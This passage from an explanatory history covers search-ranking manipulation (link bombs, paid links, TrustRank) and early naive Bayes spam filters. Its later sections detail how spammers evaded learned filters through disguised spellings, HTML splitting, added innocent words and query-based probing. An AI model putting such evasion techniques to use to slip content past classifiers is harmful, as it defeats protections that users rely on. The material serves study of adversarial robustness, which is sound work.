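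A page could now rank for words that its author had never written. Brin and Page noted that their engine could return a page that did not exist if other pages linked to it. In a link bomb, many people link to the same page with the same link text so that it ranks first for that phrase. In April 2001 the blogger Adam Mathes asked his readers to do this to a friend's site with the words "talentless hack", and called it Google bombing.

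The best-known link bomb attached the phrase "miserable failure" to President George W. Bush's page on the White House site. Other activists then aimed the same words at Jimmy Carter, Michael Moore and Hillary Clinton. Metaxas dates the start of the campaign to early 2001, but Bush had only just taken office then. It is much more likely to have begun in late 2003, when the press started to report it.

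Link bombs were probably easy because few pages competed for phrases like these. The same number of links would have had little effect on the results for "hotels". But link bombs exposed a problem that restarting the surfer from trusted pages does not solve, because the participants had real sites with real readers. The links came from other people, as the theory required, but those people had agreed beforehand on what to say. In January 2007 Google announced that a change to its algorithm had reduced the effect of many link bombs.

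### Bought and traded links

The argument that links were safe because they cost money holds only if a link costs more than it earns the buyer. If a page scores 1,000 and has 20 outgoing links, each link is worth 0.85 × 1,000/20 = 42.5 to the page that receives it, nearly as much as the closed farm of 100 pages. A company that sells furniture or insurance can pay a good deal for that. Buying links is also effective against a personalised version of PageRank, as long as the seller's page has a legitimately high score under that version.

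By 2002 there was an open market in links. Search King, an Oklahoma company, sold links on other people's sites at prices based on each site's PageRank. Google lowered Search King's own PageRank, and the company sued. In 2003 a federal court dismissed the case, holding that a PageRank was Google's opinion, which the US Constitution protected as speech. The ruling left Google free to penalize any link sellers it could find.

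In February 2011 the New York Times reported that the department store J. C. Penney had been at or near the top of Google's results for months, for searches such as "dresses", "bedding" and "area rugs". A consultant working for the newspaper found about 2,000 pages, many on unrelated or abandoned sites, that linked to the store with phrases like these. Penney denied authorising the links and fired its search consultants. Google lowered the store's rankings after the newspaper asked about them, but by then the store had benefited from paid links through a holiday season.

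Site owners without money could trade links. Metaxas describes "mutual admiration societies", whose organisers invited anyone with a certain minimum PageRank to exchange links so that everyone's score would rise. He also describes spammers who pretended to run an organisation that gave awards for web design. Winners displayed the award, an image that linked to the spammers' sites.

Spammers could get some links for free. Some posted addresses on unmoderated message boards, so that respectable sites linked to them without the owners' knowledge. Others built what Gyöngyi and colleagues call a honey pot, a set of useful pages, such as copies of Unix documentation, with hidden links to spam. People who linked to the documentation unknowingly raised the spam's score. In January 2005 Google, Yahoo and Microsoft's MSN agreed to give no credit to links marked "nofollow", so owners of blogs and message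 boards could make visitors' links worthless to spammers. Site owners who wanted to sell links could still leave them unmarked.

### Recognising links that nobody meant as praise

A search engine that could identify honest links would not need to change its formula. Brian Davison, a computer scientist at Rutgers University, made an early attempt to identify them in *Recognizing Nepotistic Links on the Web* (2000). He called a link "nepotistic" if it existed for reasons other than the merit of the page it pointed to. This covers links inside a farm, but also advertisements and many ordinary links between pages of one company. Davison labelled a collection of links by hand and used it to train a decision tree, a program that learns a series of yes-or-no tests from examples. The tests used properties of the linking and linked pages, such as similarities in their addresses. He reported high accuracy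 in these first experiments.

Davison's program learned from data, unlike nearly all the search technology that people were manipulating at the time. It was a classifier inside a ranking system set by hand. A spammer who knew which features it used could have changed them, for example by registering farm sites under different names on different networks. Davison's experiments did not include a spammer who did this.

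Spammers were soon making such changes. *Challenges in Web Search Engines* (Henzinger, Motwani and Silverstein, 2002) divides web spam into text spam, link spam and cloaking. According to the paper, spammers at first put a block of links to all their other pages at the bottom of every page. Such a link farm, in which every page links to every other, is easy to spot, so they moved on to rings of sites and to random links among the members of a group. Henzinger and Silverstein worked at Google, so the paper is good evidence of what people inside a search company were seeing, though it does not measure how common these practices were.

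The pattern of links alone is not enough to identify a link farm. A cluster of sites that repeatedly link to each other may be a farm or a group of organisations that work together, and Gyöngyi and colleagues consider the two hard to distinguish in general. At the time, search companies employed people to find offenders and remove them from the index. This was slow and expensive, so the researchers wanted to find out how much could be done with a small amount of human judgement.

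### TrustRank

TrustRank rests on the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones. An expert identifies a few good sites, and the program passes trust from them along their links. Each site divides its trust among the sites it links to, and the trust shrinks by a factor of 0.85 at every step. If t is the list of trust scores, this is

t = α × M × t + (1 − α) × s

where α is 0.85, M is a table that records how each site divides its score among its links, and s spreads the restarts equally over the approved sites and gives every other site nothing. This is the PageRank calculation with a surfer who restarts only from vetted pages. TrustRank therefore returned to the kind of PageRank that section 6.1 had called virtually immune six years earlier. Its contribution was a practical way of choosing the pages and a test on a large part of the web.

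To choose sites for TrustRank, Gyöngyi and colleagues ran PageRank with all the links reversed, which favours sites from which a surfer can reach many others. The top 25,000 results were heavily biased towards spam. Spammers had copied an entire public web directory, with all its outgoing links, either as a honey pot or to rank well on search engines that rewarded pages for linking to good sites. So manipulation aimed at other systems had biased the selection before TrustRank existed.

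The researchers removed every site that was not in a major web directory, which left about 7,900, and checked the top 1,250 by hand. They approved 178. A site had to be free of spam and, to make it likely to stay that way, run by an identifiable institution such as a university, a company or a government body.

For the test, they divided the 31 million sites into 20 groups, each holding 5% of the total PageRank, and drew 50 sites at random from each. Of these 1,000 sites, 748 were usable, and 135 of those were spam. They then ranked all the sites by TrustRank and divided them into groups of the same sizes as the first groups.

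| | Ranked by PageRank | Ranked by TrustRank |
|---|---|---|
| Top five groups | Almost 20% spam in the second group | Virtually no spam |
| Where spam is common | Peak of 50% in the ninth and tenth groups | Marked increase in the lower groups, with 31% in the eleventh |

Spam sites from the second PageRank group fell by seven groups on average. This is a large effect, but the sample was small, with at most 50 usable sites from each PageRank group, so "almost 20%" is no more than about ten sites. One of the inventors, who had spent time watching a search company's experts work, also judged all the sites. The researchers acknowledge the risk of bias and say they could not find an outside expert with weeks to spare.

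TrustRank could score bad pages too high and good pages too low. In a seven-page example, a bad page with one link from a good page scored 0.13, while one of the good pages scored 0.12. Another good page scored zero because no page linked to it. On the real web, more than 13 million of the 31 million sites had no incoming links, so TrustRank could not separate new, honest sites in that group from spam. The researchers considered this tolerable because such sites ranked low anyway.

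As in Marchiori's experiment, nobody was yet trying to beat the method when the test sites were collected. A spammer who knew about TrustRank would have stopped building farms and tried to get links from sites close to the approved ones. This would have been harder than making pages, but possible through message boards, honey pots and link sellers.

### The cost of spamming a trusted ranking

Farach-Colton and colleagues later worked out mathematically how much trusted pages help. In their model, a spammer can create any number of pages for free, acquire existing pages at a cost by buying or hacking them, and choose the links on all the pages he controls. He cannot acquire a few trusted pages. The researchers define a ranking's spam resistance as the highest ratio of cost to score that the engine can force on the spammer.

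Any ranking that does not use trusted pages provably has zero spam resistance. A spammer could copy the entire web, creating two identical halves. One half must receive at least 50% of the total score, and the engine has no way to distinguish the original from the copy. Nobody has copied the whole web, but Pereira's 25 million copied pages exploited the same weakness on a smaller scale.

If the surfer restarts from a trusted page, new pages have a score of zero until a link leads her to them. A spammer who buys an existing page can redirect its links to his own pages and keep her there until she restarts, which takes 1/0.15, or about 6.7, pages on average. His total score is therefore at most about 6.7 times the score of what he bought. This cap limits the damage but does not prevent it, and it helps only if a page's price rises with its score. The search engine can raise the price by monitoring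 high-scoring pages closely and removing them if someone takes them over.

Restarting the surfer at a trusted page also makes the ranking less accurate. If the surfer restarts from one page 15% of the time, that page must have at least 15% of the web's total score, however obscure it would otherwise be, and the pages near it benefit too. A ranking centred on John McCarthy's home page would suit few people except his colleagues. Farach-Colton and colleagues study a remedy that they say Google used. It runs the calculation separately from each of several trusted pages, gives every page its lowest score, and scales the scores so that they add up to one. This removes the inflated scores around each starting page, because they appear in only one of the runs. They prove that this method gives accurate scores on networks where the surfer's starting page soon stops affecting where she is likely to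 be. However, the guaranteed resistance to spam falls by a factor of about three times the number of starting pages.

The phrase "virtually immune" was therefore too strong even for the personalised versions. They are immune to pages that a spammer creates, but not to pages that he buys or breaks into, or whose owners he tricks into linking to him.

### Web spam as propaganda

Metaxas argues that web spam works for the same reasons as propaganda. A ranking function that treats links as recommendations is modelled on how people form opinions of each other, so he expects it to have the same weaknesses as human judgment. He matches each generation of search engines with a trick from *The Fine Art of Propaganda*, a 1939 handbook by the Institute for Propaganda Analysis. Link farms are the "bandwagon", which persuades people that everyone else already agrees. Traded links between sites on unrelated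 subjects are "testimonials", like an actor's praise for a medicine. Link bombs are "card stacking", the selective use of facts and falsehoods.

Some of these matches are loose. "Miserable failure" would fit better under "name calling", and Metaxas uses it as his example of that technique elsewhere in the paper. But the comparison does show which assumption failed. PageRank treats links as independent votes, while spammers, like propagandists, arrange many votes in advance. Links also can't express distrust through a negative weight, so a page that links to a fraud to warn people about it raises the fraud's score.

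His preferred remedy was to give each user a personal view of the web's links. A spammer has to deceive only a few search engines, but personal rankings would make the job as hard as that of a propagandist, who has to influence the opinions of millions of people separately. This is again close to the personalised PageRank of 1998, with each user choosing whom to trust. Choosing well would be hard for users, though, since Metaxas also reports that college students often check only one source and have trouble recognising trustworthy ones.

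### Policing links in 2025

Google's spam policies still prohibit buying or selling links to affect rankings, exchanging links excessively, and using automated programs to create links. A site may sell a link as advertising if it marks the link so that it passes no credit. In December 2022 Google announced that SpamBrain, its machine-learning spam detector, could identify sites that bought links and sites that existed to sell them, and that the credit from those links would be cancelled. SpamBrain applies Davison's idea to the whole web, but Google has not published the error rates outsiders would need to judge how well it works.

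Some of the trade has moved from links to whole pages. A company that wants to rank for "best credit cards" can pay a newspaper to host its page, so that the page benefits directly from the newspaper's reputation. Google banned this in 2024 under the name "site reputation abuse". Publishers objected that these partnerships were a legitimate source of income, and on 13 November 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Google was unfairly demoting their sites. The Commission said it aimed to finish within twelve months.

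## Mail filters that learned from examples

Programs could learn from mail more easily than from web pages, because users already sorted their messages into folders and a program could count how often words appeared in each folder. Between 1996 and 2002, this method spread from a few research projects to software that anyone could install.

### Sorting mail into folders

William Cohen, a researcher at AT&T Laboratories, wanted filters that ordinary users could read and correct. His 1996 paper *Learning Rules that Classify E-Mail* described RIPPER, a program that produces keyword rules from mail a user has already sorted into folders. To build a rule for a folder, RIPPER adds one word test at a time until the rule matches no message outside that folder. It then adds more rules until every message in the folder matches at least one. One set of rules in the paper files a message as a call for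 papers if its subject line contains "cfp" and "95", or if its body contains "call" and "papers".

A user could have typed the same rules into Outlook Express by hand, but a learned filter picks its words from examples. Cohen compared RIPPER with a method based on tf/idf, the word weighting that early search engines used, on eleven sorting problems taken from three colleagues' mail. RIPPER made less than half as many errors on six of the problems and was never significantly worse. Much of the learning took place within about 200 examples, which for many users was a few days' mail.

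Jason Rennie's program ifile, whose copyright also dates from 1996, sorts mail into folders with naive Bayes. Rennie writes in *IFILE(1)* that it treats a message as an unordered collection of words and looks for the folder whose words match best. When the program misfiles a message, the user moves it, and a command updates the word counts. Rennie's tutorial uses a spam message as its example, but he last revised the tutorial in 2003, so it doesn't prove that anyone used ifile against spam in 1996.

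### Naive Bayes as a sum of evidence

Naive Bayes starts from the odds that a message is spam, meaning the probability that it is spam divided by the probability that it is legitimate. Bayes' theorem gives the odds after reading the message as the odds beforehand, multiplied by how much more likely those words are in spam than in legitimate mail. If the words occur independently within each class, that last factor is a product with one term per word. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

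log-odds of spam = ln(P(spam)/P(legitimate)) + Σ ln(P(word | spam)/P(word | legitimate))

The first term is the prior log-odds, which depends only on how much of the user's mail is spam. P(word | spam) is the share of spam messages that contain the word. Words more common in spam raise the total, and words more common in legitimate mail lower it.

Suppose 40% of a user's mail is spam (all numbers here are invented). The prior log-odds of spam are ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.4. "Free" occurs in 20% of spam and 2% of legitimate mail, so it adds ln(10) = 2.3. "Offer" occurs in 15% of spam and 3% of legitimate mail, so it adds ln(5) = 1.6. A message with both words has log-odds of 3.5, or a 97% probability of being spam. If it also contains "meeting", which is ten times as common in legitimate mail as in spam, the log-odds fall to 1.2 and the probability to 77%. Some versions also count the absence of a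 word as evidence in the same way.

Under the independence assumption, the presence of one word does not change the probability of another within spam or within legitimate mail. This is false, since messages containing "sexy" are more likely than others to contain "sex". A filter that adds the full weight of both words counts some of the same evidence twice.

The filter can still sort mail well, because it only has to put each message on the correct side of a cut-off. Double counting usually pushes a spam message's score too high and a legitimate message's score too low, which does not change how either is classified. Double counting does harm when a legitimate message contains several related spam words, because together they can outweigh everything else in the message.

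### Why 0.999

In 1998, Sahami, Dumais and colleagues described a filter in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* that classified a message as spam only if the probability that it was spam was above 99.9%. They set the threshold this high to avoid losing legitimate mail.

Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, worked out what this number implies. Let p be the probability that a message is spam, and suppose that blocking a legitimate message is λ times as bad as letting a spam message through. Blocking has an expected cost of λ × (1 − p), and letting the message through has an expected cost of p. Blocking is therefore better when

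p/(1 − p) > λ, or equally, p > λ/(1 + λ)

A threshold of 0.999 corresponds to λ = 999, so blocking one legitimate message counts as much as letting 999 spam messages through. In log-odds, the threshold is ln(999), or about 6.9. The invented message with "free" and "offer" scored 3.5, so it would get through even though it is 97% likely to be spam.

### The Sahami experiments

The researchers, from Stanford and Microsoft Research, started with 1,789 real messages, 1,578 of them spam and 211 legitimate. They trained the filter on the first 1,538 and tested it on the 251 that arrived later. They discarded words that appeared fewer than three times, then kept the 500 features most informative about whether a message was spam.

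They ran the test with three sets of candidate features. The first contained only words from the subject and body. The second added about 35 hand-picked phrases, such as "FREE!" and "be over 21", many of them from an existing set of hand-written rules. The third added about 20 other signs. These covered the type of address the sender used (spam almost never came from .edu, the domain of American universities), whether the message had attachments, what time it arrived, and how much of the subject line consisted of symbols like "$" and "!". Most of these 20 signs came out of one short brainstorming meeting.

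In the table below, precision is the share of blocked messages that were spam, and recall is the share of spam that the filter blocked. The counts follow from the published percentages, which imply 175 spam and 76 legitimate messages in the test.

| Candidate features | Precision | Recall | Legitimate messages blocked | Spam let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 97.1% | 94.3% | 5 | 10 |
| Words and phrases | 97.6% | 94.3% | 4 | 10 |
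| Words, phrases and other signs | 100% | 98.3% | 0 | 3 |

The words-only result shows how far off the probabilities were. The filter blocked 170 messages, rating each more than 99.9% likely to be spam. If those ratings had been right, at most one in a thousand blocked messages should have been legitimate, but five of the 170 were. Sahami and colleagues acknowledged that the independence assumption made the probabilities inaccurate, and kept the threshold because it seemed reasonable when they looked at the values.

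"A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail" also tested splitting spam into pornography and everything else, in the hope that a filter would learn each type better. On a smaller collection of 1,183 messages, the split lowered recall from 94.2% to 77.0% and precision from 98.9% to 95.5%. The paper attributes the drop mainly to the filter having to estimate more numbers from fewer examples of each type.

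The legitimate messages in these collections were a weakness, because people had chosen to keep them, while real mail also includes many messages that people read once and delete. For a more realistic test, the researchers trained the filter on 2,593 messages that one user had received over a year, then ran it on all 222 that arrived the following week. It caught 36 of the 45 spam messages and blocked 3 of the 177 legitimate ones. One of the three was a spam message that somebody had forwarded with the words "Check out this spam...". The other two were news stories about hype in the search engine industry.

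The researchers concluded that the filter was practical for commercial use, but their own weighting of errors does not support this. They counted blocking a legitimate message as 999 times as bad as letting a junk message through. The filter blocked three legitimate messages and let through nine junk ones, for a total of 3 × 999 + 9 = 3,006, compared with 45 for no filter. The researchers based their conclusion on looking at the three blocked messages and deciding that the user would not miss them. That may well be true, but one week of one person's mail cannot show that the next three blocked messages would be equally unimportant.

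### Learned filters against keyword filters

Sahami and colleagues said their filter easily beat the rule set from which they had borrowed phrases, but gave no figures. Androutsopoulos and colleagues made a proper comparison between naive Bayes and Outlook 2000's keyword patterns. They found that naive Bayes caught almost twice as much spam and blocked far fewer legitimate messages on the linguistics mail where the patterns had done worse than no filter.

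Linguistics mail is unusually easy to tell from spam, so Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues (2000), in *An Experimental Comparison of Naive Bayesian and Keyword-Based Anti-Spam Filtering*, repeated the test on personal mail. They used 481 spam messages and 618 legitimate messages that one of them had received. To make the test harder, they kept only the first five messages from each correspondent, reasoning that regular correspondents would be in the user's address book and bypass the filter. They published the collection with every word replaced by a number, so that others could use it without reading the mail.

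The counts in this table again follow from the published results. The penalty is nine points for each legitimate message blocked and one point for each spam message let through.

| Mail | Filter | Spam caught | Legitimate messages blocked | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistics list | None | 0% | 0 | 481 |
| Linguistics list | Outlook patterns | 39% | 25 | 517 |
| Linguistics list | Naive Bayes | 78% | 2 | 126 |
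| Personal mail | None | 0% | 0 | 481 |
| Personal mail | Outlook patterns | 53% | 13 | 343 |
| Personal mail | Naive Bayes | 76% | 6 | 170 |

The learned filter did clearly better on both, and it beat the patterns even with a small fraction of the training data. The test favoured it slightly, because the researchers reported the number of words that gave the best result and divided the mail at random, so the filter could train on messages sent after the ones it had to classify. Neither choice is likely to account for a gap this large.

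At 999 to 1, however, even the best learned filter was worse than no filter on personal mail. It blocked only about three legitimate messages, but those alone added nearly 3,000 penalty points. Androutsopoulos and colleagues therefore thought that learned filters were usable only with a safeguard, such as returning a blocked message and asking the sender to resend it to a private address.

### Graham's "A Plan for Spam"

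Most people who installed a learned filter in the early 2000s owed it to *A Plan for Spam*, an essay by the programmer Paul Graham (2002). Graham describes spending six months writing rules by hand. Some worked well at first. Looking for the word "click", for example, caught 79.7% of his spam, with 1.2% false positives. But the last few percent of spam were very hard to catch, and stricter rules blocked more legitimate mail.

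Graham then had a program count the words in about 4,000 spam and 4,000 legitimate messages, including their headers, the lines that record where a message came from. The counts revealed signs of spam he had not thought of, such as "ff0000", the code for bright red text, which was as good an indicator as any pornographic word. He reported that the filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and blocked no legitimate ones.

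Graham's filter is a variant of naive Bayes with no prior term. It gives each word a spam probability between 0.01 and 0.99, and combines only the fifteen words whose probabilities are furthest from 0.5. To reduce false positives, it doubles the counts from legitimate mail, which subtracts ln(2), or 0.7, from each word's evidence in log-odds. The threshold is 0.9, or 2.2 in log-odds. Graham noted that the exact threshold hardly mattered because few messages scored near the middle. Such extreme scores are expected from a method that counts related evidence several times.

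Graham thought probabilities were better than the points awarded by hand-tuned filters like SpamAssassin, because nobody knew what a point meant. Diary @ telent's *Paul Graham, A Plan for Spam* (2002) mentions that taking the logarithms of the probabilities also produces a score, so the difference is smaller than it sounds. The real advantage of Graham's approach was that the scores came from counting mail instead of tuning by hand.

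Graham's essay spread quickly. *Paul Graham provides stunning answer to spam e-mails* (Livingston, 2002) recommended it to readers of the trade magazine InfoWorld on 20 August 2002. By February 2003, a copy on the mailing list nettime came with a note that many programs had followed from it. Graham told Haskins in an interview that he had not invented the idea, only a variant that worked well and was easy to implement.

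Graham had not known about the earlier research until readers wrote to him. In a January 2003 talk, which Slashdot reproduced, he traced Bayesian spam filtering to two papers from one 1998 conference, the Microsoft paper and another by Pantel and Lin. Androutsopoulos and colleagues had overlooked the second. Pantel and Lin's filter, SpamCop, caught 92% of spam with 1.16% false positives, according to LinuxSecurity's text of the talk, *Better Bayesian Filtering*. Graham's filter caught 99.5% with under 0.03% false positives, and he thought this difference explained why nobody had taken up the idea in 1998. The two filters ran on different people's mail, which may account for some of the difference.

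### What they expected spammers to do

All of these researchers expected mail to change. Cohen observed that his rule for calls for papers would need "95" changed to "96" within months. But no one was trying to defeat his program, because nobody who sends a call for papers wants to keep it out of the right folder.

Spammers were opponents, but Sahami and colleagues hardly treat them that way. They cite the changing nature of junk mail as a reason to use a filter that learns, but never consider that senders might change their mail because of the filter. Senders controlled several of the signs that removed the last false positives. For example, most spam arrived at night, but a spammer could easily send it at noon. The perfect precision in the paper's table therefore holds for senders who do not know what the filter measures.

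Androutsopoulos and colleagues pointed out that a message is spam because someone mailed it blindly to thousands of people, whatever it says. Its words are only a proxy, and filtering by them worked because spam at the time was written in what they called "a distinctive genre". They did not ask what would happen if spammers gave up the genre. They did anticipate that spammers might get around their safety net by using a program to read the private address in a returned message and write to it. They proposed including a riddle, such as naming the capital of France, which spammers could not practically answer thousands of times by hand.

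Graham asked how well spammers could get past the filter if they knew exactly how it worked. On 16 August, a reader of Slashdot (2002) asked what would happen when a few smart spammers got hold of the analysis.

Graham argued that spammers can change everything except their message. Spam is mostly sales pitches and most people's ordinary mail is not, so a filter can recognize spam by its sales vocabulary. Replacing an "o" with a zero makes spam easier to catch once the filter has seen the altered word, because no legitimate message contains that spelling. Spammers could still send a bland note asking the reader to look at a link, but few people would respond. Even with exciting pitches, at best 15 people in a million responded to spam, compared with 3,000 in a million for a mailed catalogue. Graham also wanted every user to have a filter trained on their own mail, so that a spammer could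 not tune one message to pass them all.

The argument shows that spammers cannot easily leave out incriminating words, but they can also beat a filter that adds up evidence by adding innocent words. Graham's essay includes an accidental example, an advertisement from a company called Hostex. It contained "guarantee" and "prices", which together add 6.4 to the log-odds of spam. But it also contained "perl", "python" and other words from Graham's own correspondence, and the total for the fifteen words the filter counted was about −35.

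Graham's figures cast doubt on his view that this message would probably have failed with anyone who did not work on programming languages. Without the five most innocent words, the other ten still add up to about −12. Two of those ten are his first name and surname, which would not help with another user. But "quite", "various" and "difficult" together contribute almost −9, and a spammer can put such words into any sales pitch.

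## Messages rewritten to pass a learned filter

Evasion means changing an item, such as an email, so that an unchanged classifier gets it wrong. A year after his first essay, Graham (2003) wrote in *So Far, So Good* that spammers could get past a Bayesian filter only by using fewer words that count as evidence of spam or more words that count as evidence of legitimate mail. Spammers were already trying both, but his filter still caught over 99.7% of his spam, so he did not think either was working.

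People often called the second method "Bayesian poisoning". That name better suits attacks that corrupt a filter's training data, because added words can also fool a filter that has finished training.

### Hiding incriminating words

A naive Bayes filter has no weight for a word it has never seen, so a spammer who spells "viagra" in a new but readable way keeps the word from counting as evidence of spam. John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the free mail-sorting program POPFile, presented a catalogue of such tricks at MIT in January 2003. In *The Spammer's Compendium* (2003), he said that spammers seemed to have noticed POPFile and similar programs and started to respond. Computerworld's *Uh-oh* gives his simplest examples, including "V1agra" and "V i a g r a".

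Other tricks used HTML, the markup language of web pages, which most mail programs can also display. If a spammer puts an HTML comment, a note in the code that the reader never sees, in the middle of "free", the mail program shows the whole word, but a filter that splits the text at the markup finds only "fr" and "ee". A spammer can also replace a letter with its numeric code, which the mail program turns back into the letter. Graham-Cumming (2004), in *Novelty, Trends and Questions*, shows a more laborious method, in which the spammer puts fragments of text into table cells and a fixed-width font lines them up on the screen to form words.

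These tricks mostly exploit the parser, the part of a filter that splits a message into words. *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (Wittel and Wu, 2004) pointed out that they have little effect on the statistics behind the filter. The filter learned its weights from examples, but a programmer wrote the parser by hand and had to revise it for each new trick. *Is your spam filter really adaptive?* (Zdziarski, 2008) complained that machine learning had turned into the cat-and-mouse game between spammers and filter developers that Bayesian filters were supposed to end. It proposed a parser that would learn how best to split up messages.

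### Adding innocent words

Many spammers left the sales pitch unchanged and added random words, hoping that the filter would treat some of them as signs of legitimate mail. Delio (2004), in *Random Acts of Spamness*, quotes an advertisement for a sexual stimulant that contained "Daphnia blue-crested fish cattle, darkorange fountain moss". Experts told her that the technique was not new but was quickly becoming common.

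Companies disagreed about whether adding words to spam defeated Bayesian filters, and their opinions matched what they sold. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, noticed that Postini and Cloudmark, which sold other kinds of filter, said it did. Process Software, which sold a Bayesian filter, said the added words had little effect. Graham agreed with Process Software, arguing in December 2002 that a spammer would need especially innocent words, such as the names of a user's friends or terms from the user's work. These are different for every recipient, and a spammer cannot find them out.

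### What each trick does to the score

Suppose a filter blocks every message with log-odds above 6.9, the threshold that Sahami and colleagues used, and a spam message scores 10. The spammer has to remove at least 3.1 points. A word that is three times as common in legitimate mail as in spam subtracts ln(3), or 1.1, so three of them are enough:

10 − 3 × ln(3) = 6.7

The spammer can also disguise one word that is 50 times as common in spam as in legitimate mail. The filter does not recognise the new spelling, so the message loses the ln(50), or 3.9, that the word contributed:

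10 − ln(50) = 6.1

If users report these messages and the filter retrains on them, the disguised spelling counts against the message, as Graham had predicted. If the filter rates the spelling as 100 times as common in spam as in legitimate mail, the spelling adds 4.6 to the score, bringing it to 10.7. The message now scores higher than it did undisguised, so the spammer has to invent another spelling.

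Retraining also weakens the innocent words, but unlike retraining on "V1agra", this can make the filter block legitimate mail. Suppose each of the three words used to occur in 3% of legitimate mail and 1% of spam, but spammers have used them so much that they now occur in 3% of spam too. After retraining, their weights fall to zero and the spam message scores 10 again. But a legitimate message that contains all three words also loses their protection. If it scored 5 before, it now scores 8.3, and the filter blocks it.

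| Trick | Score before retraining | Score after retraining | Effect of retraining on legitimate mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word disguised | 6.1 | 10.7 | Almost none |
| Three innocent words added | 6.7 | 10 | Messages with those words score up to 3.3 higher |

SpamBayes and DSPAM, two other free filters, counted a word only once per message, while POPFile counted every repetition. Virus Bulletin's *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (2006) showed that spammers could exploit POPFile's method by repeating one good word. In the example above, one innocent word used three times would subtract the same 3.3 points as three different words. Web spammers had already used repetition to raise a page's score.

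### Guessing which words are innocent

Graham-Cumming tested whether random words could get spam past POPFile and presented the results at MIT in 2004. He added the words to a short spam message and sent the altered copies to himself. Only 0.04% of them got through.

Wittel and Wu, at the University of California, Davis, got a different result with SpamBayes. They trained it on 3,000 spam and 3,000 legitimate messages, then added between 10 and 400 words to a very short advertisement for a program that removes spyware, making 1,000 versions at each length. One set used words from a dictionary, and the other used a list of common English words with those typical of spam removed. SpamBayes can mark a message as spam, legitimate or "unsure".

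| Words added | Dictionary words: unsure | Dictionary words: passed as legitimate | Common words: unsure | Common words: passed as legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 516 | 0 | 984 | 0 |
| 100 | 978 | 0 | 57 | 943 |
| 200 | 731 | 269 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 400 | 142 | 858 | 0 | 1,000 |

Of the 1,000 messages with 50 common words, 984 became "unsure" and none passed as legitimate, although Graham-Cumming later summarised this as 50 common words being enough to get past SpamBayes. An "unsure" rating helps the spammer only if the user looks through those messages and sees the advertisement.

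Wittel and Wu then added the original advertisement to the training data and repeated the test. With 100 common words added to each message, 735 still passed, down from 943. The original advertisement did not contain the added words, so training on it did not teach the filter to associate them with spam.

CRM114, a third free filter, caught every message in the same experiment, and adding common words tended to raise a message's spam score. Wittel and Wu suggested that some of the added words formed sequences that the filter associated with spam. A spammer who adds words at random controls which words appear but not their order, so a filter that also uses word sequences may be harder to fool this way.

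SpamBayes developers questioned the test. Meyer (2004), in *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, was concerned about how the researchers seemed to have trained the filter, and others pointed out that the test messages had very few header lines, which most Bayesian filters use heavily. But when Meyer repeated the experiment the next day with a newer version of SpamBayes, the filter did worse. With 50 common words added to each message, 319 of 1,000 passed as legitimate. His base message had scored only 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1, however, which was already close to the filter's "unsure" range, while Wittel and Wu's had scored 1.0. The experiments show that short messages with little incriminating evidence are easy to disguise, but they are weaker evidence about ordinary spam.

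In 2005, Lowd and Meek ran a much larger test in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, training two filters on 500,000 messages that volunteer Hotmail users had labelled. One was naive Bayes, and the other was a maximum entropy filter, which also adds up a weight for each word but sets all the weights together to best predict the labels. The maximum entropy filter let through 31% less spam than naive Bayes when both blocked 10% of legitimate mail. The researchers attribute part of that high rate of blocked legitimate mail to users who had labelled messages wrongly. Both filters were easier to beat when they could block only 5% of legitimate mail.

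In tests, adding random dictionary words to spam made it more likely to be caught. By 2004 most mail was spam and much of that spam contained random words, so an arbitrary word was more likely to be a sign of spam than of legitimate mail. Adding common English words helped, but getting half of the blocked spam past a filter took about 850 to 2,100 of them, depending on the filter and the source of the words.

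Lowd and Meek made their best guesses by looking for words that were frequent in publicly available English text but rare in a public archive of spam. With words from Reuters news articles, a spammer needed only 112 to get half of the blocked spam past a naive Bayes filter. Against a maximum entropy filter, 149 words from old Usenet posts were enough. But the best source for one filter was the worst for the other, and a spammer who knew neither filter could not have told in advance which source to use.

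Lowd and Meek trained one filter for all users, so Graham's argument about the names of friends does not apply. A shared filter cannot use the names of one person's friends as evidence, and its innocent words are those that are innocent for most people. A spammer can identify those words from newspapers.

### Finding innocent words by testing them

A spammer who can see which messages arrive can learn which words get them past a filter. In the second part of his experiment, Graham-Cumming put a web bug in each message, a remote image that alerts the sender when someone opens the message. He sent himself the same advertisement 10,000 times with different random words, and whenever a copy got through, he trained a second filter on the words in it. The BBC, quoted in Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004), called this second filter the "evil" filter. It eventually produced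 a small set of words that could get the advertisement through.

The words that got spam past Graham-Cumming's filter included "Berkshire" and "Marriott". A participant in the mailing-list thread *spam classification breaker* guessed that he had stayed at a Marriott for a conference in Berkshire, and saw this as one reason personal filters are hard to beat. Finding the words took 10,000 messages, and they worked against one man's filter. Graham-Cumming could have stopped the attack by setting his mail program not to load remote images.

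The same participant described an easier attack on a personal filter, which he had seen a few times. The spammer finds something the recipient has posted to a public mailing list and sends the advertisement as a reply, with the original subject and text. The quoted text helps the message pass because people's own posts are full of words that their filters score as innocent. This takes more work than sending one message to millions of addresses, and he thought the resulting message made a poor sales pitch.

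Graham-Cumming's method reveals almost nothing as long as the filter blocks every message. Lowd and Meek got around this with a program that starts with a legitimate message that the filter accepts and a spam message that it blocks. The program removes words from the legitimate message one at a time, then adds words from the spam, and sends each version to the filter until one is blocked. That version differs from the one before it by a single word, so it is usually only just over the threshold. The program then adds dictionary words to the blocked version, one at a time. If adding a word gets the message delivered, the filter must treat that word as a sign of legitimate mail.

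This finds innocent words quickly, but not the strongest ones. A slower version of the program finds the innocent words with the largest weights by comparing them with incriminating words. The next table shows how many words each method needed to get half of the blocked spam through.

| How the attacker chose the words | Naive Bayes: words needed | Naive Bayes: test messages | Maximum entropy: words needed | Maximum entropy: test messages |
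|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess from public text | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| First innocent words found by testing | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
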